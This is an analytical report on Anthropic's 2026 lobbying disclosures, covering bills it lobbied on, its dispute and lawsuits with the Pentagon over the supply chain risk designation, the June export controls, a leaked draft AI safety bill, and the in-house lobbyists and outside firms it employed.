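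Anthropic listed the KIDS Act in both quarters, describing it both times as part of a "Kids Online Safety Package". In the second quarter it added that its interest included the bill's AI provisions. The new GUARD Act entry concerns chatbots more directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in October 2025 after parents told Congress that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and make chatbots regularly disclose that they are not human.

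Anthropic's terms already require users of the Claude app to be at least 18, so a ban on companions for minors would hurt it less than it would hurt a company with many teenage users. Age verification could still affect it, because every adult user might have to prove their age. These interests conflict, and neither entry shows how Anthropic balanced them.

The three jobs bills concern a subject on which Anthropic's leaders have been outspoken. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a forecast that annoyed White House staff, according to Albergotti. Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department any layoffs caused by AI. The department would publish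 the results, which would help to test forecasts like Amodei's.

The other two are the Economy of the Future Commission Act and the Workforce Transparency Act. Anthropic's description of its lobbying on the first is extremely uninformative. In its first-quarter report, the company wrote that it had lobbied on the act's "provisions related to economy of the future". In the second quarter it changed this to "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence".

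The same phrase, or a near copy of it, is the only description for nine of the twelve numbered bills in the second quarter. It is useful for a long bill about the intelligence agencies, because it narrows the subject, but it adds nothing to the title of a bill that is entirely about AI. The Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act is in between. Its title suggests a bill about protecting systems such as power grids and pipelines, and Anthropic's entry shows that some part of it involves AI.

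The list also isn't ranked by importance, so one phone call about the Workforce Transparency Act would look the same as three months of work on chip exports. Axios described Anthropic's second quarter as focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. Those choices are reasonable, but the list doesn't show that Anthropic focused on them. Anthropic used the word "safety" only in the entry for the children's package, and Axios's "AI safety standards" seems to be a reading of the much broader "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

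### Which side Anthropic was on

The reports omit which side Anthropic took on a bill, and this can matter a great deal, as its lobbying against a moratorium on state AI laws shows. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Congress had passed few AI laws, while the states were considering hundreds of bills a year and had enacted about a hundred in 2024. Supporters of the ban said that so many different laws would confuse the industry and slow it down. Opponents said that the ban would remove the only rules in place without replacing them.

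On May 30, Albergotti reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. He cited two people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment. Less than a week later, Amodei confirmed the company's position in a *New York Times* essay, calling the moratorium too blunt and proposing a federal transparency standard instead. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

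A company lobbying against the moratorium and one lobbying for it could both have disclosed their work as "H.R.1, provisions related to artificial intelligence". A reader with only those two reports would know that both companies had lobbied on the bill, and might conclude that they were allies. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium became known through anonymous sources and then a newspaper essay.

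The episode is not evidence that Anthropic's lobbying worked. Albergotti expected it to make little difference because the moratorium already faced obstacles in Congress and the courts. The final vote was nearly unanimous, and many governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups had also opposed the measure.

### What a general entry can cover

Anthropic listed "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" in both quarters, a subject that could describe almost anything a company would tell Congress about AI. Such a broad entry can hide specific proposals, such as the confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices and that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft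 represented the company's "Advanced AI Framework". Anthropic had been advocating that framework to federal and state lawmakers since June.

Anthropic's report for the $2 million quarter, which ended in June, lists 25 entries, and the framework is not among them. Nothing suggests that this omission broke the rules, since a proposal without a bill number fits under "Legislation, Regulations and Standards". But someone could have read the whole report without learning that Anthropic was promoting its own plan for regulating frontier AI. The report would also leave out the company's advocacy to state lawmakers, because Anthropic's accounting method covers only federal lobbying.

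Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Politico found that the language mirrored California's AI laws, including SB 53. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine AI companies and their models. The companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to halt a model.

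The draft would also preempt some state AI laws, so Anthropic argued against one form of preemption in 2025 and for another in 2026. These positions do not necessarily conflict, because the 2025 moratorium it opposed would have removed state laws without replacing them with federal ones. Neither position is evident from the company's two 2026 reports.

AI safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He also thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team and signed both of its 2026 lobbying reports, defended the draft in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does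 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He described the draft as a translation of some of the framework's ideas, shared with a small number of offices, and not a full list of what Anthropic wanted.

Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He accepted that a company circulates a compromise rather than its ideal law, but argued that its starting point still shows what it would settle for. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Critics could press for those changes only because someone had leaked the text. A lobbying report, filed weeks after the quarter ended, would have shown only that Anthropic had discussed AI legislation.

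### Antitrust

AI companies began lobbying on antitrust in the summer and fall of 2026, but there is only indirect evidence that Anthropic was among them. Neither of Anthropic's first two reports for the year mentions antitrust.

The issue arises from proposals to slow down AI development. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If several AI companies agreed to delay more powerful models until they could make them safer, customers or the government might sue them for conspiring to restrict competition. Each company could slow down alone without that risk, but it would fear falling behind the others. An antitrust exemption would let them agree to slow down together.

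Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption. The main objection, expressed by "moat-digging" in the headline, is that an agreement among today's leaders to limit development might also protect their lead from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, raised a related doubt in September. He questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

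Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense authorization bill, as Gold (2026) reported in mid-September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. The accusation is unproven, but it gave Anthropic a concrete reason to care about an exemption.

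When the third-quarter lobbying reports came out, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that AI labs had raised antitrust. This does not establish that Anthropic was one of them, and neither does the lawsuit, since a company can be sued under a law without lobbying on it.

Amodei had argued in an essay for pacing the development of frontier AI, so an exemption would fit his views. But in October, in the statement Mowshowitz quoted, Cimino said the essay's ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. This suggests that Anthropic had no finished legislative text on pacing at that point. Anthropic could still have discussed an exemption earlier. It could have disclosed those conversations without using the word "antitrust", because an exemption in the defense bill would fall under "provisions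 related to Artificial Intelligence", the words it had already used for that bill in the spring.

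## The agencies Anthropic contacted and its disputes with the government

Anthropic reported contacting the House, the Senate and the White House Office in January to March 2026. Its second-quarter *Lobbying Report*, which covers April to June, lists those three again and adds the Commerce and Treasury departments.

In the second quarter, Anthropic listed all five bodies on the pages for the computer industry, science and defense. It listed Congress and the White House Office on the labor page, and only Congress on the health, consumer and energy pages. We can't tell from these pages whether Anthropic discussed AI in health care with anyone outside Congress, because the same health care entry appears on both the health page and the computer industry page.

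Axios wrote that Anthropic's lobbyists met with officials at the White House, Commerce and Treasury. The form shows only that the lobbyists contacted them, which could have been by email. The contact with Commerce is easy to understand because the department runs export controls, a subject Anthropic listed several times. The reason for contacting Treasury is less clear, because none of the 25 entries mentions taxes, banking or anything else that obviously belongs to that department.

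Some absences are also puzzling. Anthropic listed funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in both quarters, but not the Energy Department. And in both quarters it listed "Artificial Intelligence Procurement, DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" as a subject without listing the Pentagon as a body it had contacted. (DOW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

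### Why the Pentagon may be missing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They discussed how the military could use Claude and traded draft contract language. Amodei also met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, on February 24.

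Lobbying law has no general exemption for contract talks, and Hegseth and Michael are both senior enough to be covered officials. The explanation must lie elsewhere in the rules, and there are several possibilities.

The list of bodies covers only contacts made by a company's own lobbyists. Anthropic's reports name seven lobbyists, who do not include Amodei or Sarah Heck, the head of policy, both of whom attended the February meeting. If none of the seven contacted a covered official at the Pentagon, Anthropic could leave the Pentagon off the list, regardless of how often Amodei spoke to Hegseth.

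The lobbyists could also have dealt only with people below the rank of a covered official, such as career contracting staff. Or their messages could have been exempt, for example as written answers to an official's specific questions. The law also exempts some communications with an agency about a court case that the agency is responsible for. This exemption could be relevant from March, when Anthropic sued. In April, Anthropic asked the Pentagon directly to withdraw its decision against the company, and MLex, a legal news service, reported that the request drew on evidence already before the court.

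An outside firm such as Ballard Partners, which Anthropic also hired, may have contacted the Pentagon on Anthropic's behalf, in which case the contact belongs in that firm's report rather than Anthropic's. The omission could also be a mistake.

Anthropic's two reports do not show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. A company can lobby on Pentagon procurement without contacting the Pentagon. Congress writes procurement law and the president can overrule the secretary of war, so a company in a dispute with the department has good reason to lobby both.

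### The contract and its limits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon appeared to have few doubts about the company's security before 2026. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support Top Secret projects.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In the lobbying reports, "Acceptable Use Policy" refers to these limits.

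The dispute started in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This turned a disagreement over one company's terms into a question of procurement policy for the whole industry, which may be why Anthropic listed AI procurement in general as well as the Pentagon's.

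The two sides were closer on the uses themselves than their quarrel suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in the matter. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it.

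Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that it considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. The company also argued in the talks that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not rule out the surveillance that worried Anthropic. The Pentagon could reply that Congress, not a software company, should close gaps in the law.

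### The supply chain risk designation

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or its partners, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were odd together, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

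Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said no defense contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

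The formal steps followed within a week. Drawing on the court's opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, Anthropic received it by email on March 4, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on March 6 to remove the company's products within 180 days.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. He read it as covering only the use of Claude within Pentagon contracts, which would let a defense contractor keep using Claude for its other customers. He also described recent talks with the department as productive and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during a transition. Negotiations continued after the designation, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District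 of California found that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and had told Anthropic "we are very close here."

Anthropic's lobbying report for January to March lists "Supply Chain Risk." If the phrase refers to the designation, most of that lobbying probably took place in the last five weeks of the quarter. Anthropic also raised the acceptable use policy when lobbying on that year's defense bills. Lawmakers could use those bills to write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would give Anthropic what it wanted without a concession from Hegseth.

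### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge each separately.

| | District court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law used by the Pentagon | Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
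| Early ruling | For Anthropic, March 26 | For the Pentagon, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |
| Next step | Government planned to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, October 13 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo that relied largely on the idea that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military had installed them. The government had since backed away from that argument, and Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin accepted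 that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but objected to the much wider penalties. The government planned to appeal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

The Washington court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It balanced a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the ruling quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, and held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's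 job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic then asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives. The court had not yet decided on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. In the meantime, Anthropic has won against one designation but lost against the other, which is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

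Very little of the spending on this litigation should appear in the lobbying totals. Judges are not covered officials, so court briefs are not lobbying contacts, and the legal fees for writing them are not lobbying expenses. Two federal lawsuits of this size may well have cost Anthropic more than its Washington lobbying did. The entries on procurement and supply chain risk cover the company's efforts outside court to persuade Congress and the White House in the dispute.

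### The June export controls

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told the company to block access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Oninvest, an investment news site. Citing Bloomberg, Oninvest adds that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a special export license. The order could apply to foreign employees working in the United States because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

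Stratfor's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for every customer that day. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Its older models stayed available.

The administration did not comment on its reasons, according to Oninvest. Its most likely concern was hacking. Anthropic had launched its new model with limits on the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and the government may have doubted that those limits would hold against foreign users. Lingering hostility from the Pentagon dispute is another possible reason. That Sunday, Hegseth posted that his department had removed Anthropic from its building "forever" and that every passing day proved the decision right, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon also announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows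 off Anthropic's models. These statements show that relations were still bad, but Commerce gave the order, and there is no direct evidence that it acted on the Pentagon's behalf.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the same weekend to argue against the controls. Sending technical staff suggests that it was contesting a technical judgment, perhaps about what the models could do or how well its safeguards worked. The company also had a commercial reason to object, because it had lost the use of its two best models three days after releasing them.

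The government lifted the controls around July 1, less than three weeks after imposing them. It did so after negotiations with Anthropic, but how much these contributed to the decision is unknown. ModernAction's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* says that more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access, but it is unclear when everyone else did. By July 17, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls as temporary.

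The clearest trace of the episode in Anthropic's second-quarter report is the addition of the Commerce Department to the agencies contacted. The first-quarter report had listed Commerce's chip export rule as a subject, but not the department as contacted. The June controls are an obvious possible reason for the new contact, but they applied for only the last 18 days of the quarter, and the lobbyists could have gone to Commerce earlier to talk about chips. The engineers' trip would not explain the listing by itself, because the law requires Anthropic to list only the agencies that its lobbyists contacted. At least one of the seven lobbyists must have contacted Commerce as well.

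### Whether the disputes drove the spending

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by $720,000 in the quarter of the Pentagon ultimatum and by another $410,000 in the quarter of the export controls. Axios described the company as "flooding the zone" on Capitol Hill while it fought the Pentagon in court. Together, the two disputes threatened so much of Anthropic's business that they probably affected its lobbying spending.

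The disputes do not fully explain the increase in Anthropic's lobbying spending, which had been rising since 2023. In the second quarter of 2025, months before the argument over GenAI.mil, the company reported spending 6.1 times as much as a year earlier, a faster rate of growth than in either quarter of 2026.

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, roughly $850,000 more than if its earlier growth rate had continued. Its quarterly spending grew from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $840,000 in the last quarter of 2025, an average of about 36 percent a quarter. At that rate, it would have spent about $2.7 million in those six months. If spending had instead kept rising by the same average dollar amount, about $106,000 a quarter, the total would have been $2 million and the excess about $1.5 million.

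Even if the disputes caused all of the excess, they would account for between a quarter and a little under half of what Anthropic spent in those six months. The range is wide because the earlier growth was uneven, and neither way of projecting it forward is clearly better.

A large part of the $410,000 increase in the second quarter probably went to people and firms that Anthropic was already paying in April. If the whole increase was a response to the export controls, Anthropic spent an extra $23,000 a day from June 12 to June 30, on top of the roughly $17,000 a day it averaged in the first quarter. That is possible in an emergency, but less likely.

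The Pentagon dispute could have affected spending earlier than the public timeline suggests. Amodei and Michael began exchanging emails on December 4, two weeks before Anthropic's new contract with Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid took effect, so the company may have hired the firm because it expected a dispute. The firm's registration offers little support for this, because it mentions neither procurement nor the Pentagon.

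OpenAI's lobbying is a useful comparison because it rose to a record in the same two quarters. OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon and announced a deal with it on February 27, the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Its first-quarter spending still rose by 79 percent from a year earlier. Anthropic's more than quadrupled, so a cause specific to Anthropic may have contributed, although Anthropic also started from a lower base. In the second quarter, spending rose at similar rates, by 26 percent at Anthropic and about 20 percent at OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect for that quarter because the government also delayed OpenAI's latest model.

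Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that AI and chip companies were already lobbying more in the third quarter of 2025, so something was evidently pushing up spending across the industry. For the second quarter of 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) cites the midterm elections and the two companies' planned stock market debuts. Both would have given Anthropic reasons to expand in Washington even without its disputes with the government. The explanations also overlap, because a company about to sell shares has a particular interest in avoiding surprises like the one on June 12.

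The disputes most likely sped up an expansion that was already under way. The Pentagon dispute probably had the larger effect, because it lasted for months and coincided with the bigger increase. In the third quarter, after Commerce lifted its controls, combined lobbying by Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia rose another 23 percent, according to POGO. That rise fits a broader trend better than a brief response to the events of June, although Anthropic's share of it is unknown.

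## Anthropic's own lobbyists and the firms it hired

Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside lobbying firms in the first quarter of 2026, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). The company reported a total of $1.56 million, which leaves about $1.07 million for its own lobbyists, other employees' time, overhead and trade association dues.

Anthropic paid its outside firms an estimated $170,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $260,000 in the fourth. These rough estimates are the differences between the lobbying spending Anthropic reported, $1.01 million and $840,000, and the higher figures in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, $1.18 million and $1.1 million. The Examiner seems to have added the firms' income to totals that should already include it.

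On those figures, outside fees nearly tripled in two quarters. They rose by about $230,000 in the first quarter of 2026, roughly a third of the $720,000 increase in Anthropic's total lobbying spending. The rest of the increase must have gone to the company's own lobbying operation or to dues.

### The seven in-house lobbyists

Anthropic named the same seven lobbyists in its first two reports for 2026. The first-quarter report discloses previous government jobs for the three new lobbyists, Anthony Cimino, Benjamin Merkel and Justin Maturo. For the other four, the table uses older disclosures collected by Legilist, and Legis1 for Mary Croghan's committee jobs.

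The second-quarter *Lobbying Report* lists all seven as working on the three broadest areas: the computer industry, science and defense. The last column shows who also worked on the four narrower areas.

| Lobbyist | Earlier government jobs | Narrower areas, April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Cimino | House Financial Services Committee, 2007–2012 | Health, consumer issues, energy, labor |
| Mary Croghan | White House Office of Cabinet Affairs, 2020; housing department, 2019–2021; House Judiciary and Homeland Security committees | None |
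| Leah Graham | White House, from 2003; Commerce Department, 2005–2007 | Health, consumer issues, labor |
| Justin Maturo | Offices of Reps. Derek Tran, Mark Takano and others, 2011–2026; special assistant at the Pentagon, 2024–2025 | Energy, labor |
| Benjamin Merkel | Office of Sen. Patty Murray, 2012–2024; White House liaison to the Senate, 2024–2025 | Labor |
| Brian Peters | Office of Rep. Jay Inslee, from 2001 | None |
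| Jared Powell | Chief of staff to Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, 2021–2024, and Rep. Lee, 2024–2025 | Health, energy, labor |

Three of the seven lobbyists have Republican backgrounds. Powell worked for McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington state. Croghan served in the first Trump administration and, according to the Examiner, as a senior Republican aide on the Judiciary Committee. Graham worked in George W. Bush's administration. Three others worked for Democrats. Merkel worked for Murray, Maturo for Tran and Takano, and Peters for Inslee. Merkel and Maturo also served in the Biden administration. Cimino, who leads the team, disclosed a committee job but did not name a party.

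The narrower pages give some idea of who worked on what. Powell worked on health and energy, and his former boss chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles both. Only Graham and Cimino worked on the two children's safety bills under the consumer code. Cimino, who heads the team, is the only person listed on all seven pages.

The defense page is less helpful because it names all seven lobbyists. Maturo is the only one known to have worked at the Pentagon, so he would have been a natural choice for the dispute with it, but the report doesn't link him to it in particular. The first-quarter report lists all seven on each of its three pages, so it doesn't show who worked on which subject.

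### Additions and departures

A lobbyist marked as "new" may already have been an employee. Albergotti named Merkel as an Anthropic legislative analyst in May 2025, at least seven months before the quarter in which the company first listed him as a lobbyist. Merkel could have spent those months on research or policy writing without meeting the legal tests for a lobbyist. The increase from four named lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025 to seven in early 2026 therefore overstates how many people Anthropic had just hired.

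Albergotti also gave Merkel as an example of policy staff who had worked for Republicans, but the five jobs listed in the filing were all for Democrats, four in Murray's office and one in the Biden White House. Legis1 says Powell was McMorris Rodgers's chief of staff for 11 years, but his disclosure gives him that title for a little over three years, after earlier jobs handling her communications.

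Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, was still among its listed lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025 but is on neither of the 2026 lists. She had been a lawyer for Representative Derek Kilmer, for Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee and for the Biden Justice Department. She may have left the company or moved to work that no longer counted as lobbying. Anthropic removed no lobbyists in its second-quarter report.

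In August 2026, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Someone in that job might meet senior officials often and still fall below the 20 percent threshold for a registered lobbyist.

Lobbying reports can also leave out consultants. The Daily Beast reported that Harrison Fields, a deputy press secretary in the Trump White House until August 2025, had been consulting for Anthropic since 2025. Fields said he was not on the company's staff and did not lobby. If he only advised Anthropic on how to present itself to the administration, a lobbying report would not have to name him. His fee might still count toward Anthropic's reported lobbying expenses if his advice was meant to help someone else prepare for a lobbying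 contact.

### The outside firms

Oprysko counted six firms that Anthropic hired between late 2025 and June 2026, three in each year. The five that can be identified are Fierce Government Relations and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, which started in late 2025, and Avenue Solutions, Navigators Global and Ballard Partners, which started in 2026. She did not name the sixth. Anthropic already had three firms, so it may have had as many as nine by the summer.

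The fees in the table come from Legis1 and cover each firm's work through September 2025. The party backgrounds of the first three firms and Avenue come from the Examiner.

| Firm | Start | Party background | Income from Anthropic through September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquia Group | March 2023 | Republican founders | $620,000 |
| Tower 19 | By September 2025 | Democratic | $220,000 |
| Continental Strategy | May 2025 | Republican founders | $180,000 |
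| Fierce Government Relations | November 1, 2025 | Mostly Republican | Not yet hired |
| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | December 17, 2025 | Two lobbyists from Republican offices, two with no jobs listed | Not yet hired |
| Avenue Solutions | January 1, 2026 | Democratic | Not yet hired |
| Navigators Global | February 11, 2026 | No party given | Not yet hired |
| Ballard Partners | January–June 2026 | Bipartisan, with close ties to Trump | Not yet hired |

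For 2026, Oprysko gives only the firms' combined income of $490,000 in the first quarter. That averages about $54,000 for each of the nine firms, or $18,000 a month. The amounts probably varied a good deal, and any firm that started late in the quarter may have earned very little. Oprysko reported no departures, so the three older firms may all still have been working for Anthropic in mid-2026.

**Aquia Group** is the oldest of the firms. congress.wiki, a site that summarizes lobbying filings, lists $240,000 in income from Anthropic over four filings, the latest from January 2026. The named lobbyists are Austin Agrella, Sarah Rogers Burke, Stoney Burke, Ryan Dattilo and Austin Higginbotham. They lobbied on export controls, AI infrastructure, the GAIN AI Act and procurement standards, among other subjects, so Anthropic was already lobbying on procurement before the Pentagon's ultimatum of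 February 2026.

Carlos Trujillo, ambassador to the Organization of American States in Trump's first term, founded **Continental Strategy**, and Alberto Martinez manages it, according to Responsible Statecraft. Martinez was Marco Rubio's chief of staff in the Senate and a senior strategist for his 2010 campaign, according to Martinez's company biography. Rubio is now secretary of state. These Republican ties help explain why a client would choose the firm, but they don't show that Trujillo or Martinez personally lobbied for Anthropic.

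**Fierce Government Relations** registered six lobbyists. Jake Vreeburg had been policy director for Representative Elise Stefanik and the House Republican Conference, and had also worked at the National Security Council. Patrick Clifton was a special assistant to President Trump from 2017 to 2019. Kate Hull and Mike Chappell had worked for Republican members of Congress. The other two, Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick, had White House jobs, but the form doesn't list which president they served.

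The form lists identical job histories for Blalock and Chadwick, including the post of confidential assistant to the education secretary. This looks like a copying error, though both could have held the same posts at different times. Legis1 describes Fierce as a firm with deep bipartisan connections, but every lobbyist on the registration whose party can be identified came from a Republican office.

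In its registration, Fierce Government Relations listed AI safety and governance, national security, export controls, and energy generation, transmission and permitting. It also listed "America's AI Action Plan", the Trump administration's AI strategy. The list is broader and more specific than the single sentence on AI in the registration Kountoupes signed six weeks later.

Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid named four lobbyists. Like Powell, David Peluso had been chief of staff to McMorris Rodgers. He had also been chief of staff to Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. Adam Hechavarria had been legislative director for Senators Todd Young and Kelly Ayotte, both Republicans. The firm listed no covered positions for Lisa Kountoupes or Lori Denham, though either could have held one before the twenty-year period that firms must disclose. Fierce listed Hull's work for Senator Bill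 Cohen, who left the Senate in 1997, though it didn't have to go back that far.

Navigators Global listed Andy Keiser, Christopher Cox, James Carter, Ryan Berger and Sarah Rogers as its lobbyists, according to congress.wiki. They lobbied on AI policy, filed under the codes for computers and science. Avenue Solutions has clearer political ties, since it advertises three decades of "well-established relationships with Democratic Members and their staff". Both firms started work for Anthropic before the Pentagon's ultimatum, so the ultimatum can't have prompted Anthropic to hire them, but the earlier contract talks might have.

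### The Ballard hiring

Ballard Partners is the best-known firm on the list. Brian Ballard built it in Florida before becoming a fundraiser for Trump. Susie Wiles and Pam Bondi worked there before Trump made them White House chief of staff and attorney general in 2025.

Ballard Partners earned more than $88 million from federal lobbying in 2025, the year Trump returned to office. That was over 350 percent more than in 2024 and made it the highest-earning firm in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). Sludge (2026), an investigative news site, includes Ballard and Continental among six firms led by Trump fundraisers or former Trump staff, which together earned $145 million from new lobbying clients in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ballard Partners Links With Australian Firm TG Public Affairs* (2026) calls Ballard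 bipartisan but attributes its growth to its ties with the administration.

Clients had a practical reason to pay for those ties. *Top Lobbying Firms*, by Woolley and Ackley, cites one lobbyist who said the president himself was driving most of the action in Washington and another who said successful lobbyists had to be "really White House strong". Both remarks fit Anthropic's position in 2026, because President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products and could reverse that order without a vote in Congress.

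Anthropic may have hired Ballard before the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of March 3, so the hiring was not necessarily a response to it. Oprysko wrote on June 24 only that Anthropic had retained Ballard since the beginning of the year, a period that includes about two months before the designation and more than three after it.

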